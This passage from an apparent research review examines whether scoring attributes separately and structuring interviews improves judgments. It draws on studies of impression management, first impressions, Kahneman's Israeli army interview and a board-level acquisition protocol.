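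The table does not fit their explanation well. Teachers who scored only the attributes looked for the same evidence and gave a mean of 2.81, while those who scored the attributes first and then the whole gave 3.11. Both groups did the same thing when they scored the attributes, so the order can hardly have caused the difference. Perhaps the attributes-first teachers were generous. There were only six of them, and the teachers in the last column worked three months later in another place.

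The recommendation also depends on an unaided overall score being the right standard, which is the point in dispute. The study measured shifts in scores and agreement, but no outcome that could settle this. Agreement was about 95% in both orders, counting scores one point apart as agreeing.

The teachers' comments while scoring are more helpful. One who scored the attributes first talked through them for two single-spaced pages of transcript and spent one sentence on the overall score. Another described adding the overall score as "like icing on the cake." A teacher who started with the overall score had to remind herself that the attribute scores did not have to match it. Teachers seem to bring whichever type of score they give second closer to the first. A committee that wants to keep a general impression from influencing its attribute scores therefore has some reason to give the overall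 score last, but that score will probably not add much independent information.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of postponing the overall judgment. Such a test would randomly assign people to give it before or after the attribute scores, then check both groups' judgments against an outcome such as later job performance.

### When analysis does worse

Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, objected that researchers usually compared people's intuition with an ideal formula applied without mistakes, so intuition could never do better. He wanted to compare a person's intuition with the same person's attempt at analysis.

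Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, recruited 21 highway engineers for about 20 hours each. The engineers judged the capacity, safety and beauty of 40 stretches of rural road in Colorado, using three methods at least a week apart. First they watched film strips of the roads. Then they saw each road as a bar graph of eight to ten measurements, such as lane width. Finally they wrote their own formulas to calculate the answers from the same measurements. The study compared their answers with the capacity given by a standard engineering manual, the accident rate over seven years, and 91 citizens' opinions of how the roads looked. It tested accuracy and how people combine information, because the engineers did not have to score the attributes themselves.

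In *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition*, the published version of the study, Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1987) reported that the more intuitive methods "frequently outperformed" analysis. For capacity, 11 of 20 engineers were more accurate with the film strips or the bar graphs than with their formulas. The same was true of 11 of 21 engineers for safety and 3 of 21 for beauty.

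These counts are less impressive than they sound, because each formula had two rivals. If the three methods had been equally good, one of the other two would have beaten the formula for two-thirds of the engineers, or about 14 of 21. The formulas did slightly better than that for capacity and safety and much better for beauty. The engineers had never tried to calculate beauty before and could think of nothing except to "add up the factors", and their formulas reached an average validity of 0.91. (The task was unusually easy for a sum, as 14 of the citizens had also supplied the ratings of each road's features.)

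Hammond and colleagues found that analysis can produce enormous errors. One engineer meant to give some less important safety measurements a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, and his formula's validity was 0.07. Another put an extra minus sign into his capacity formula, which then had a validity of −0.57. Correcting that and a smaller slip raised it to 0.88 and moved him from the worst engineer on the task to the best. People judging from a film strip don't make mistakes like these, but a committee adding up scores in a spreadsheet can, so it would be sensible to check that the totals look right for a few cases whose quality is obvious.

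The researchers also compared the methods after removing these slips and the engineers' inconsistency in the other two tasks. The number who did better without their formulas rose from 3 to 14 for beauty, and to 12 each for capacity and safety. The formulas had done better mostly because they treated every road the same way, as Goldberg had found with his models of clinicians.

A different objection is that thinking about the parts can make a good initial judgment worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than those who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less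 well than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler think giving reasons harms judgment by drawing attention to whatever is easy to put into words, which may not be what matters. They think rating many attributes does harm by making every option look moderately good, so people distinguish less between them.

The second finding is more troubling for decomposed judgment, because those students rated features separately, as they would on a scoring form. But they then chose by judgment, and Wilson and Schooler did not compare their choices with a simple sum of the ratings. The result resembles that of Einhorn's biopsy study, where doctors coded useful features and then gave an overall rating that predicted nothing. It is a warning about procedures that collect separate scores and leave the final decision to judgment, but it is less informative about procedures that add the scores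 up. The outcome was agreement with experts, which is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy when students choose courses but a weaker one for jam, where a student can disagree with experts without being mistaken.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded that a preference that changes after reflection may be better informed, so they looked for harmful consequences and found that people who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with what they had chosen. Other researchers, including Halberstadt and Levine (1999), have also reported that reflection reduces agreement with experts. These experiments are related to the jam and course studies, but direct replications are hard to find. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel made a video that teaches students how to run the jam study, but it is a demonstration, not a new test of the result.

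In 2009 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made a bolder claim, that experts predicted football results better when they thought about them unconsciously. González-Vallejo and Phillips (2010), in *Predicting soccer matches*, re-examined the evidence and called it "tenuous" on both theoretical and statistical grounds. Their criticism does not refute Wilson and Schooler, who made no claim about unconscious thought, but Wilson and Schooler's result is based on few students and deserves a proper replication.

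### An irrelevant influence

Participants in all three of Arkes and colleagues' 2010 experiments preferred overall ratings, even though separate ratings did better on the statistical tests. The third experiment, on job applicants, explored a possible reason, which the researchers call "gamesmanship". People may prefer overall ratings because they make it easier to give weight to something appealing that ought not to count, and nobody can tell afterwards. The results suggested that separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant cues, as they should if this explanation is right.

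An experiment summarised in *Strategic Finance*, a magazine for management accountants, comes closest to a test of resistance. In it, 120 MBA students played a shop manager evaluating two sales associates. One was the better salesperson, and the other had the organisational skills for a vacant job as assistant manager. Half of the students gave each associate only an overall rating, while the other half also rated each performance measure separately. Half of each group knew in advance that they would have to promote one of the two associates, which should not have affected how they rated the associates' performance in their present jobs.

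When the students did not know about the promotion, they gave the same overall ratings in both formats. When they knew, students who gave only an overall rating rated the associate who suited the new job higher than did students who also rated the separate measures. Some students raised the rating deliberately to justify the promotion they were planning. Others seem to have raised it without noticing, because the coming decision drew their attention to the skills the new job would require.

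Separate ratings therefore reduced the influence of an irrelevant factor, even though the students still formed the overall rating by judgment. Writing down a score for sales probably makes it harder to ignore sales in the overall rating. However, the associates existed only as descriptions, and the manager's own plan swayed the ratings. An associate who charmed the manager in conversation might have received higher separate scores as well.

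## Do good impressions still get through?

Personnel psychologists call job applicants' efforts to charm the people who score them impression management. The term covers honest behaviour, such as describing a real achievement attractively, as well as flattery and lying. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which 81% of job applicants admitted to at least one lie in their last interview, with an average of about two. It also cites evidence that interviewers are poor at spotting such lies and that hiring experience does not seem to help.

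Interviews are therefore a good place to look for direct evidence on whether structure and separate scores resist persuasion.

### Tactics, interview scores and performance ratings

Researchers usually divide the tactics into two kinds. Applicants use self-focused tactics to seem competent, for example by drawing attention to their successes, and other-focused tactics to be liked, for example by agreeing with the interviewer or praising the company. Most studies measure how much each applicant used these tactics and correlate that with the interviewer's ratings.

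Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, pooled such studies and also asked whether the tactics correlate with later performance. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, pooled 18 articles with a total sample of 8,635. The table compares their correlations with those that a 2014 review by Levashina and colleagues found for structured interviews.

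| Estimate | Tactics | Interview ratings | Job performance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrick and colleagues, 2009 | All | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Levashina and colleagues, 2014 (structured interviews) | Self-promotion | 0.26 | – |
| Levashina and colleagues, 2014 (structured interviews) | Other-focused | 0.13 | – |
| Peck and Levashina, 2017 | Self-focused | 0.24 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Peck and Levashina, 2017 | Other-focused | 0.17 | 0.25 |

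If all the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.47 means that, of two applicants, the one who uses more tactics gets the higher interview rating about 66% of the time. With a correlation of 0.15, the same applicant later gets the higher performance rating about 55% of the time.

The drop from 0.47 to 0.15 suggests, but doesn't prove, that interviewers give tactics too much credit. Performance depends on many things that no interview could reveal, so most of what interviewers notice will correlate more strongly with their own scores than with later performance. A fairer test compares applicants who got the same score. If interviewers give tactics too much credit, the heavier users of tactics in this group should do worse at work. They will do worse if the correlation between tactics and interview scores, multiplied by the interview's validity, is greater than the correlation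 between tactics and performance.

For structured interviews, multiplying 0.26 by the validity of 0.42 that Sackett and colleagues estimated gives 0.11, which is less than 0.15. For unstructured interviews, 0.47 times 0.19 is 0.09. By this test, neither kind of interview gives tactics too much credit, although the test is lenient towards unstructured interviews, whose scores are so noisy that almost any useful cue adds something to them. The 0.15 may be too high, because it is a correlation with performance ratings, and employees can charm the supervisors who give them. If tactics correlated only 0.05 with the work people actually do, both kinds of interview would give tactics too much credit.

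Peck and Levashina's results suggest that this worry is justified. Employees who flatter their supervisors, do them favours and agree with them tend to get better performance ratings (a correlation of 0.25), though perhaps agreeable employees really are more useful. Self-promotion has a weaker effect on supervisors than on interviewers, presumably because supervisors have seen the person work and can check the claims. The performance ratings come from employees who use these tactics on the job, so they don't show whether charm in an interview predicts good work.

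Peck and Levashina also estimate that the correlation between tactics and interview ratings varies widely, from −0.07 to 0.50 in the middle 80% of settings. It was 0.36 for people already in the labour market and 0.15 for students, so experienced workers seem to be better at using these tactics. Many interview experiments use students, so they may underestimate how much practised applicants can raise their ratings.

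### Real applicants in Taiwan

Barrick and colleagues concluded that applicants' tactics for making a good impression have the most effect in unstructured interviews. Tsai, Chen and Chiu (2005), in *Exploring Boundaries of the Effects of Applicant Impression Management Tactics*, cite two similar studies that fit this conclusion. Self-promotion correlated 0.40 with interviewers' views of how well the applicant suited the job in the study with unstructured interviews, and 0.21 with interviewers' evaluations in the one with structured interviews.

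Tsai and colleagues then studied interviews for real jobs, with 151 applicants and 43 interviewers at 25 firms in Taiwan. After each interview, the applicants reported how much they had smiled, nodded and talked up their skills. The interviewers evaluated the applicant and reported how structured the interview had been, for example whether they had asked everyone the same questions and evaluated each answer. One of the researchers waited outside and timed the interviews with a stopwatch.

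Self-promotion raised the evaluations. An applicant one standard deviation higher on self-promotion got an evaluation 0.28 standard deviations higher, with other factors held constant. Smiling and nodding made no difference on average, perhaps because nearly everyone did so.

Structure weakened the effect of smiling and nodding but had no significant effect on self-promotion. This makes sense if structure mainly directs the interviewer's attention to what applicants say. Even when everyone is asked about past successes in the same words, applicants can still describe them as flatteringly as they can, and the interviewer then scores that description. Preset questions and a score for each answer may therefore give little protection against a persuasive answer.

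Self-promotion had almost no effect when the job involved little contact with customers, so interviewers may have treated it as a relevant skill for sales and service jobs. It also had less effect in longer interviews. Its weight drops from 0.22 in the full model, for an interview of average length (34 minutes), to roughly 0.08 for one of 55 minutes. Tsai and colleagues think interviewers learn more in longer interviews and can see through empty claims. But interview lengths weren't assigned at random. Longer interviews went with better evaluations, and interviewers may have kept talking to people they liked. The result on structure has the same problem, because firms that structure their interviews probably differ in other ways too.

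The applicant's physical attractiveness had the largest weight in the study, 0.45. That figure is hard to interpret because the interviewers rated attractiveness themselves, right after the interview. Liking an applicant may have improved their opinion of the applicant's looks, as with the students who watched Nisbett and Wilson's Belgian instructor.

### Attribute scores and the overall verdict

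Tsai and colleagues measured only a general evaluation of each applicant, so their study does not show whether the tactics raised the overall verdict directly or by first raising the scores for separate attributes. A committee that adds up attribute scores by rule prevents the direct effect, but the tactics could still raise the scores it adds up.

In *Interviewers' Sensitivity to Impression Management Tactics in Structured Interviews*, Lievens and Peeters (2008) recorded 88 students in structured interviews for a real training programme, having told them to make the best impression they could. Trained coders counted every impression management tactic the students used. Then 55 psychology students and 18 professional interviewers watched some of the tapes. They scored interpersonal skills, adaptability and perseverance, each straight after the relevant answer, and gave an overall evaluation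 at the end.

Lievens and Peeters divided the explained variation in the overall evaluations between the three attribute scores and the tactics. The attribute scores accounted for 89% to 94%, depending on the type of interviewer and question, and the tactics for the remaining 6% to 11%. Lievens and Peeters concluded that tactics matter little compared with the attributes the interviewers were supposed to judge. Professionals were about as sensitive to tactics as students.

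This is reassuring only about the direct route. The analysis treats the three attribute scores as measures of competence, but they were the opinions of the same person who gave the overall evaluation. Self-promotion correlated with all three, at 0.20, 0.21 and 0.31 for the student interviewers and at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.24 for the professionals. If a self-promoting manner raised each attribute score, the analysis would attribute its effect to competence. But the correlations may not reflect bias, because a good answer to a question about a time you persevered almost has to count as self-promotion.

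The professionals' three attribute scores correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.48, and the students' at 0.19 to 0.28. Both groups drew on the same set of tapes, so real links between the attributes probably do not explain the difference. The professionals may have formed a more unified impression of each candidate, or the students' scores may have contained more noise. Either way, experience did not seem to help interviewers judge the attributes separately.

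### The same person, honest and then selling

Studies that compare different applicants cannot easily separate charm from ability, because charming people may also be more able. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by interviewing each participant twice. Participants answer honestly in one interview and as if applying for a job in the other. Their real qualities stay the same, so any rise in their scores counts as a persuasive impression.

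Earlier experiments compared separate groups, with mixed results. In one, people who tried to look good scored no higher than people who answered honestly. In another, which used professional interviewers and offered $50 to the top scorers, those who tried to look good scored moderately higher. Buehl and colleagues pointed out that the honest group in the second experiment may not have been very honest, because they were practising for real job interviews and probably still wanted to impress. Buehl and colleagues instead asked the same people to answer both honestly and as applicants, and found that they scored higher as applicants.

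In 2024 Benedikt Bill, Klaus Melchers and two colleagues at Universität Ulm used this method to compare traditional and structured interview questions. Traditional questions ask about goals and attitudes, for example, or ask applicants to describe themselves. The structured ones asked what people had done in the past or would do in a particular situation. Participants did two interviews, both with eight questions of each type, answering honestly in one and as an applicant in the other.

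Ratings were higher in the applicant condition for both types of question, but they rose more for the traditional ones. People reported increasing their use of tactics by about the same amount for both types. Impression management therefore seems to have worked on both, but less well on the structured questions, perhaps because it is harder to improve a detailed account of how you calmed an angry customer than an answer to "What are your strengths?" The experiment is the clearest evidence that structure helps, but it compared types of question, so it does not show whether persuasion affects separate scores less than one overall rating.

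When applicants sell themselves, the ranking changes only if some gain more from it than others. Suppose Ana would get 3.5 and Ben 3.0 if both were honest. If Ana gains 0.2 by selling herself and Ben gains 1.0, Ben wins 4.0 to 3.7.

In the experiment with the two types of question, people who were better at guessing what the interviewer was trying to measure improved more. Psychologists call this the ability to identify criteria. Someone who realises that a question about a missed deadline is meant to measure perseverance can choose a story that shows it. Buehl and colleagues found the same pattern, and also that people with higher cognitive ability gained more.

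Such gains may not all be error, because people who work out what an interviewer wants may also work out what a manager or a professor wants. In Buehl and colleagues' study, interview scores predicted academic performance better when people had acted as applicants than when they had been honest. The honest interviews better predicted contextual performance, meaning contributions outside a person's main tasks, such as helping colleagues. So the effect of impression management on validity depends on the outcome being predicted. A committee may lose little by letting candidates sell themselves when it is choosing a researcher, but may lose more when it wants a considerate colleague.

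### The first few minutes

Even structured interviews usually start with small talk, which psychologists call rapport building. Barrick, Swider and Stewart studied this stage in *Initial evaluations in the interview* (2010), using structured interviews for real internships. Interviewers rated candidates after the small talk and then asked the set questions. The early ratings correlated 0.42 with the final interview scores and 0.22 with internship offers.

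The first correlation might only show that interviewers are consistent with themselves. But candidates also had other interviewers, including one who skipped the small talk. The first interviewer's early ratings of competence explained an additional 5% of the variation in that other interviewer's judgments, after accounting for how likeable and similar to themselves the first interviewer had found the candidate. Early ratings of likeability and similarity did not significantly predict other interviewers' judgments. Liking seems to depend on the particular pair of people, whereas different interviewers share impressions of competence.

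Swider, Barrick and Harris (2016), in *Initial Impressions*, looked at the answers one by one. In 163 mock interviews, interviewers chatted with accountancy students for a few minutes, wrote down their first impressions, then asked 12 standard questions and scored each answer. The study is valuable because, as Fradera (2016) describes in *Psychologists have looked into the importance of the pre-interview chitchat*, expert raters scored the same answers from a video that left out the small talk.

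Students who made a good first impression tended to get higher scores from the interviewers than from the experts. The effect was strongest for the first few questions and faded as the interview went on. Swider told the trade magazine HRD, in *Your looks matter more than your resume, workplace study finds*, that the impression was basically unrelated to scores on the last handful of questions.

The early answers still count towards the average. Suppose a good impression adds half a point to each of the first four scores, which raises the average of all 12 by 0.17. If candidates' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, someone who would have beaten about 70% of the others now beats about 80%. Swider says that in his study, where the top 20% would have been invited to a second interview, first impressions moved some people near the cut-off above or below it.

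Separate scores seem to have limited the damage here because the impression faded before most of the answers. By the square-root rule derived earlier, 12 scores protect the less charming candidate better than a single overall rating if the impression's total effect is equivalent to fewer than about 3.5 fully affected answers. An effect that starts strong and fades over "the first handful of questions" could be above or below that threshold. The study did not test the comparison directly, because no group of interviewers gave only an overall rating.

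Asking interviewers to write down their first impressions may have strengthened the effect, because they might then have felt some need to be consistent with what they wrote, as Singer and LeMahieu's teachers did when they gave a second type of score. In ordinary interviews, where the interviewer doesn't write the impression down, it could have a weaker influence or last longer.

### 204 samples of first impressions

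*First Impressions at Work*, a meta-analysis published in August 2026 by Yang, Swider and colleagues, covers 145 studies with 204 separate samples. They found that people tend to form one broad evaluation of someone they meet. Impressions of different qualities, such as warmth and competence, consistently correlate, often strongly. Swider told HRD that people very rarely think someone they meet is really smart without also liking them.

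Scoring several attributes straight after a first meeting could therefore mean recording the same impression several times. The correlations do not prove this, because warm people may also tend to be competent.

In the meta-analysis, communication cues, such as tone of voice, facial expressions and gestures, had the strongest and most consistent influence on first impressions, followed by physical appearance. Content cues, such as grades, what a résumé lists and what the person says, had the weakest influence, although Swider had expected them to have the strongest. Even if content has little effect in the first minute, it may have a large effect on a decision that somebody makes after an hour of questions and a look at the file, so HRD's article goes too far in saying that a candidate's qualifications have little to do with hiring decisions.

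First impressions also last. Impressions from the first few minutes correlated at 0.51 with the same person's impressions at least a month later. The correlation between first impressions and outcomes such as hiring and performance evaluations started at around 0.5 and fell to roughly 0.3 after a month. This correlation was slightly weaker for ratings and promotions than for outcomes such as whether a manager wanted to mentor someone. Swider thinks this is because ratings and promotions usually go through some structured or documented review.

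*First impressions at work drive hiring, promotions*, a summary of the findings from Swider's university, the University of Florida, acknowledges that the study cannot show that first impressions cause these outcomes. Three explanations could account for the results. People may perceive real ability quickly. A good impression may bring better treatment, so that a manager's early favourite gets interesting projects and learns more from them. Or the people who later rate an employee may simply still like that employee.

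### Information or bias?

Many interviewers would say that first impressions are useful because they pick up something true, and some of the evidence supports them. In Swider and colleagues' study, the interviewers' first impressions correlated with the scores given by the experts who had not seen the small talk, so the first few minutes gave a preview of how well the student would answer. Fradera adds that earlier work linked good first impressions to verbal skill and extraversion, which are relevant to some jobs. The 2010 result also supports this view, since different interviewers agreed on who seemed competent.

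Agreement between interviewers is weaker support than it looks, though. Both interviewers will notice a candidate's confident voice and firm handshake, even if one of them skipped the small talk. A second interviewer removes the effect of anything peculiar to the first, such as a shared love of sailing, but can't tell real competence from a manner that impresses everybody. The experts in the 2016 study had a similar problem, because they watched video of the answers and could still see how each student looked and sounded. They also rated each student's physical appearance, voice and body language. Students who scored well on this image rating were especially likely to get inflated scores from the interviewers, but image may also have had some influence on the experts' own scores for the answers.

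The fading effect is better evidence of bias. A student should be about as competent on the twelfth question as on the first, so an accurate impression of ability should predict late scores as well as early ones. At least part of the early advantage came from the interviewers, because they scored students who had enjoyed the chat higher than the experts did after hearing the same answers. Those students may also have been more relaxed and given better answers at first.

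First impressions can be informative and still mislead interviewers. If the small talk shows that a candidate speaks clearly, the 12 answers will show it too, and the interviewer will score it there. If the first impression also raises the scores, the same evidence counts twice. A first impression improves the decision only if it contains job-relevant information that the answers lack. *Making decisions from an interview* suggests that such information may exist, because interviewers' overall judgments added some accuracy to their separate ratings. But an overall judgment at the end of an interview draws on much more than its first minutes.

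Later performance would show whether a good impression was accurate, if the people measuring it had not met the candidate. Harwood's (2024) master's thesis, *Lights, camera, persuasion*, comes closer to this test than most studies. In it, 212 people completed a mock video interview, and 168 then did two short "in-basket" tasks, working through the kind of material a human resources manager receives. People who used more honest self-promotion tended to score higher on both the interview and the tasks, so what they conveyed about themselves seems to have been partly true. The results for other tactics were mixed. The participants were not real applicants and the tasks were short, but the study at least measured their work instead of a boss's opinion of it.

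Honest accounts of one's own achievements are informative, and an interviewer who ignored them would have little left to score. Interviewers' liking for a candidate seems much less informative, since in the 2010 study it did not carry over from one interviewer to another. A polished manner lies in between, and its value probably depends on the job.

### Keeping impressions away from the scores

Swider and colleagues suggest asking a few unscored questions between the small talk and the real interview, to absorb the effect of the first impression. This would be easy to do, and it follows from the finding that the first impression affects only the early answers. But they did not test it, and whether it works depends on why the effect fades. If interviewers gradually replace their first impression with evidence from the answers, the unscored questions need to be about the job, because more small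 talk might only strengthen the impression.

They also suggest scoring the first impression explicitly, on qualities that matter for the job, such as eloquence. An interviewer who can record a good impression there may be less likely to let it raise the problem-solving score. As one of 13 equally weighted scores, the impression would make up about 8% of the total. Writing it down early could fix it in the interviewer's mind, so it would be safer to give this score last.

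A company could also have one person interview the candidate and another do the scoring. Peck and Levashina found a correlation of 0.27 between applicants' impression tactics and ratings when the rater was the person the applicant was trying to impress, and 0.11 when the rater only observed. They attribute the difference to interviewers having too little attention left to separate charm from substance while asking questions, responding and scoring. The result contradicted another prediction they had considered, that an active listener would filter out tactics better than a passive one.

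The figure for observers comes from only eight samples with 943 people, and its margin of error, −0.06 to 0.29, overlaps with the range for the interviewers. Applicants in those samples also used fewer tactics, so the observers had less to resist. Still, the result fits Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, where hiring improved when recruiters scored interviews they had not conducted. Unlike a video, a transcript would remove the voice, face and gestures that Yang and colleagues found to be the strongest influences on first impressions. It would still contain the self-promotion, which structure did not weaken in Taiwan either.

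Other remedies have a mixed record. In a 1996 laboratory experiment by Howard and Ferris, self-promotion had less effect on trained interviewers. Follow-up questions increased faking in a study cited in *How Do Situational Cues Influence Honest and Deceptive Impression Management* (Bill, Schmitz-Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2024). Warning applicants that interviewers can identify dishonest answers reduced faking somewhat in two studies and had no benefit in two others.

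Swider advises employers to rate candidates often during the interview, use several raters and consider discounting the earliest exchanges. He does not think any of this removes the effect entirely. He also describes a company that made the first impression a formal part of the interview score because most of its jobs involved dealing with customers. In the company's own data, candidates who did well on that part tended to perform better once hired.

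## Decision protocols used in organisations

Organisations have scored attributes separately in real decisions since at least the 1950s. Most accounts of the results are case reports, which describe what happened after a procedure was changed, usually in several ways at once, with no comparison group that kept the old procedure. These reports are weak evidence about accuracy but good evidence of which parts of the method people accept or resist.

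### The Israeli army interview

In the mid-1950s the Israeli army assigned Daniel Kahneman, a 21-year-old lieutenant with a psychology degree, to design a new interview for its recruits. Until then, according to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011), an interviewer chatted with each recruit for fifteen minutes and decided whether he belonged in the infantry, the artillery, the tank corps or another branch. These decisions were almost useless for predicting how the recruits would perform.

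Kahneman had read Meehl's book and concluded that the army should stop trusting overall evaluations. He picked six traits that seemed relevant to a combat unit: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what people then called "masculine pride". For each trait he wrote factual questions about the recruit's life before enlistment, such as how many jobs he had held and how often he saw his friends. According to Kahneman's account, as summarised in *Effective Interviewing* (davidkun, 2024), interviewers took the traits in a fixed order and rated each on a five-point scale before starting the next, to avoid the halo effect. A standard formula then produced the final score.

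In the Alliance for Decision Education conversation *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recalled that this brought the interviewers close to mutiny and that one of them told him, "You are turning us into robots." He asked them to concentrate on being reliable, because the choice of questions would take care of validity. As a compromise, he let them use their intuition after completing the six ratings, by closing their eyes and judging how good a soldier the recruit would be.

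Kahneman describes the results in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. After several hundred interviews, the army collected evaluations of the soldiers from their commanding officers. The six scores together predicted these evaluations much better than the old verdicts had. The closed-eyes rating did about as well as the six scores, and the combination of the two did best, so Kahneman gave them equal weight in the final formula. The original validity figures do not seem to survive. He gives none in the book, where he calls the new interview only "moderately useful", or in the 2019 article in which he and two colleagues based a business protocol on it. In *Daniel Kahneman*, a Wall Street Journal interview about hiring, he says the army found over the following decades that the system led to better assignments.

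*The Characterization and Prediction of Soldier Performance During Routine Service* (Dover, 2002) reports figures for a later version of the interview, which gave each Israeli conscript a single score from 8 to 40 covering four dimensions. The army combined that score with a cognitive test and years of schooling into a composite, which it used to place recruits. The table gives the correlations for about 2,400 soldiers in non-combat jobs.

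| What the scores predicted | Interview | Cognitive test | Schooling | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at the end of service | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Number of disciplinary violations | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| Commander's rating of technical and tactical ability | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Commander's rating as "a good soldier" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The interview did as well as or better than the cognitive test on almost everything except technical ability. The figure for rank probably overstates how well all four predictors work, because recruits with high composite scores may have got better postings and so a better chance of promotion. Among combat soldiers, every selection score predicted commanders' ratings of routine service better than their ratings of conduct in battle, and the cognitive test was the best of the three components at predicting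 the battle ratings. Dover had no overall verdicts to compare with the interview scores, so his data confirm that a structured army interview can have some predictive value but don't show that the separate scores were the reason.

The Israeli army also dropped its officer selection boards because of research results and began selecting officers entirely by computer, according to Lester (1973) in *Israeli Military Psychology, 1973*. This report for the US Office of Naval Research is a visitor's account, not a study. Lester also noticed that when the army's psychologists tried to replace officers' global ratings of their juniors with more specific items, some officers were touchy about giving up their own methods, much as Kahneman's interviewers had been.

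### The case for delaying intuition

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony conclude from the army interview that an intuitive judgment is much more accurate if people delay it until the end of a structured process. This is plausible because a judgment made last cannot influence the earlier questions or scores, and by then the interviewer has six sets of facts to base it on.

The army's results do not isolate the effect of delay. The old verdicts followed a chat, while the closed-eyes ratings followed a list of factual questions, so the interviewers had better information regardless of when they gave their ratings. To measure the effect of delay, the army would have needed some interviewers to ask the new questions and give an overall rating early, or to give one at the end without scoring the traits.

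It is also unclear why the closed-eyes rating improved the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total of the six scores and the closed-eyes rating each had a validity of 0.35 and correlated 0.6 with each other. Weighting them equally would give a validity of 0.35 × √(2 / 1.6), or 0.39. The gain could mean that the interviewers had noticed something the six traits missed, or the closed-eyes rating may only have been a second reading of the same answers, which averages out some noise. Either explanation is a good reason to collect the rating, but only the first gives any reason to let it overrule the scores.

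The compromise also made the total more vulnerable to a recruit's charm, which the factual questions had partly guarded against. Charm can hardly change the number of jobs he has held, though it may affect how the interviewer scores the answer. But it can easily affect a judgment of how good a soldier he will be, and that judgment made up half of the total.

### An acquisition, step by step

Six decades later, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony adapted the army interview into the mediating assessments protocol for business decisions. They treat an option, such as a company to buy or a site for a new plant, like a job candidate.

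Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony's main example is a board deciding whether to make a large acquisition. Normally a deal team investigates the target and writes a report with a chapter on each issue, such as revenue gains, cost savings, hidden liabilities and cultural fit. The board members read it, give their views, discuss their concerns and vote. The three researchers compare this process to an unstructured interview because, although the report covers each issue separately, the members base their conclusion on a general impression of the deal that forms as they read and talk.

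Under the protocol, the deal team first fixes the list of assessments. If the team has done its job, the chapter headings already form this list. The team then ends each chapter with a rating of how strongly the evidence supports or weighs against the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is. If the rating also reflected importance, a serious lawsuit against a minor subsidiary might lead the team to rate the liabilities as only mildly worrying, and the board could not tell this from a mild problem in the main business.

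The rating scale also matters, because words such as "strong" are ambiguous and people tend to read them to fit the impression they already have. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), who revised the protocol in *Noise*, recommend taking an "outside view" wherever possible by comparing the case with similar cases. For cost savings, the team could compare the target with other acquisitions of its type. A rating at the 60th percentile would then mean that the expected savings are better than in 60% of those deals, and everyone on the board should understand it the same way.

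The board discusses the topics in the order of the chapters. Members consider the evidence on each topic, first individually and then as a group, and accept or change the team's rating before moving on. Until they have covered every topic, nobody may make general remarks about the deal. The exception is a fact that would end the discussion anyway, such as accounting fraud at the target, which is comparable to Meehl's broken leg. The board then sees all the ratings side by side, discusses the deal as a whole and votes.

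The 2021 version adds a rule called "estimate-talk-estimate" for the individual stage. Each member writes down a rating privately, the group discusses the differences, and everybody rates again. This should help with a weakness in the 2019 example, where the board starts from a number the deal team proposed. Accepting that number is easier than arguing with it, especially for a member who has only skimmed the chapter. But the private ratings are independent only if members write them before they see the team's.

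A more serious problem is that one team writes every chapter. Its members have spent weeks on the target and may badly want the deal to happen. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony say that people who assess one aspect should not be influenced by the others, but their example relies on the team's self-discipline for this. If enthusiasm raises all the ratings by ten percentile points, the board will see a consistent but wrong profile, which may be more convincing than a report without numbers. Giving each chapter to a different person who has not met the target's managers would protect the board better, though it would take more than the "trivial extra effort" the protocol is supposed to require.

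### Why the protocol has no fixed weights

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights because executives resist them and because a formula leaves no room for intuition about how the factors interact. They also do not want the board to treat all assessments as equal. If a new technology may not work at all, the board should settle that question before it considers cost or time to market.

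Dawes's anecdotes suggest that resistance to formulas is real. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for psychosis on the grounds that it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. In 1970, Dawes proposed a points system for deciding which departments at the University of Oregon should lose fellowships, and colleagues told him that "you can't systemize human judgment." Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised it could not defend cuts based on intuition. So people may accept a formula once they have to justify their decisions to those who lose out. Boards sometimes have to justify their decisions to shareholders in a similar way.

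The argument about interactions is weaker, because Goldberg's clinicians gained very little from seeing them. Rules also outperformed judgment in Kuncel and colleagues' meta-analysis of hiring and admissions, and there is no apparent reason to expect board members to be more consistent than people who regularly make hiring decisions.

Kahneman's army interviewers gave an intuitive rating last, and a formula then averaged it with their other scores. The protocol also puts intuition last, but there the intuitive judgment determines the decision. The army found that the scores and the intuitive rating together predicted best, which supports averaging them but not letting the final judgment replace the scores.

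Suppose a board has rated an acquisition at 80 for revenue, 65 for cost savings, 30 for liabilities, 25 for cultural fit and 70 for management. The average is 54. Doubling the weight of cultural fit lowers it to 49, and doubling the weight of revenue instead raises it to 58. A director who thinks culture is all-important can therefore change the average only a little, whereas in an open discussion the same director could block the deal. Blocking it might be right, but the board would be relying on one person's view of which rating matters.

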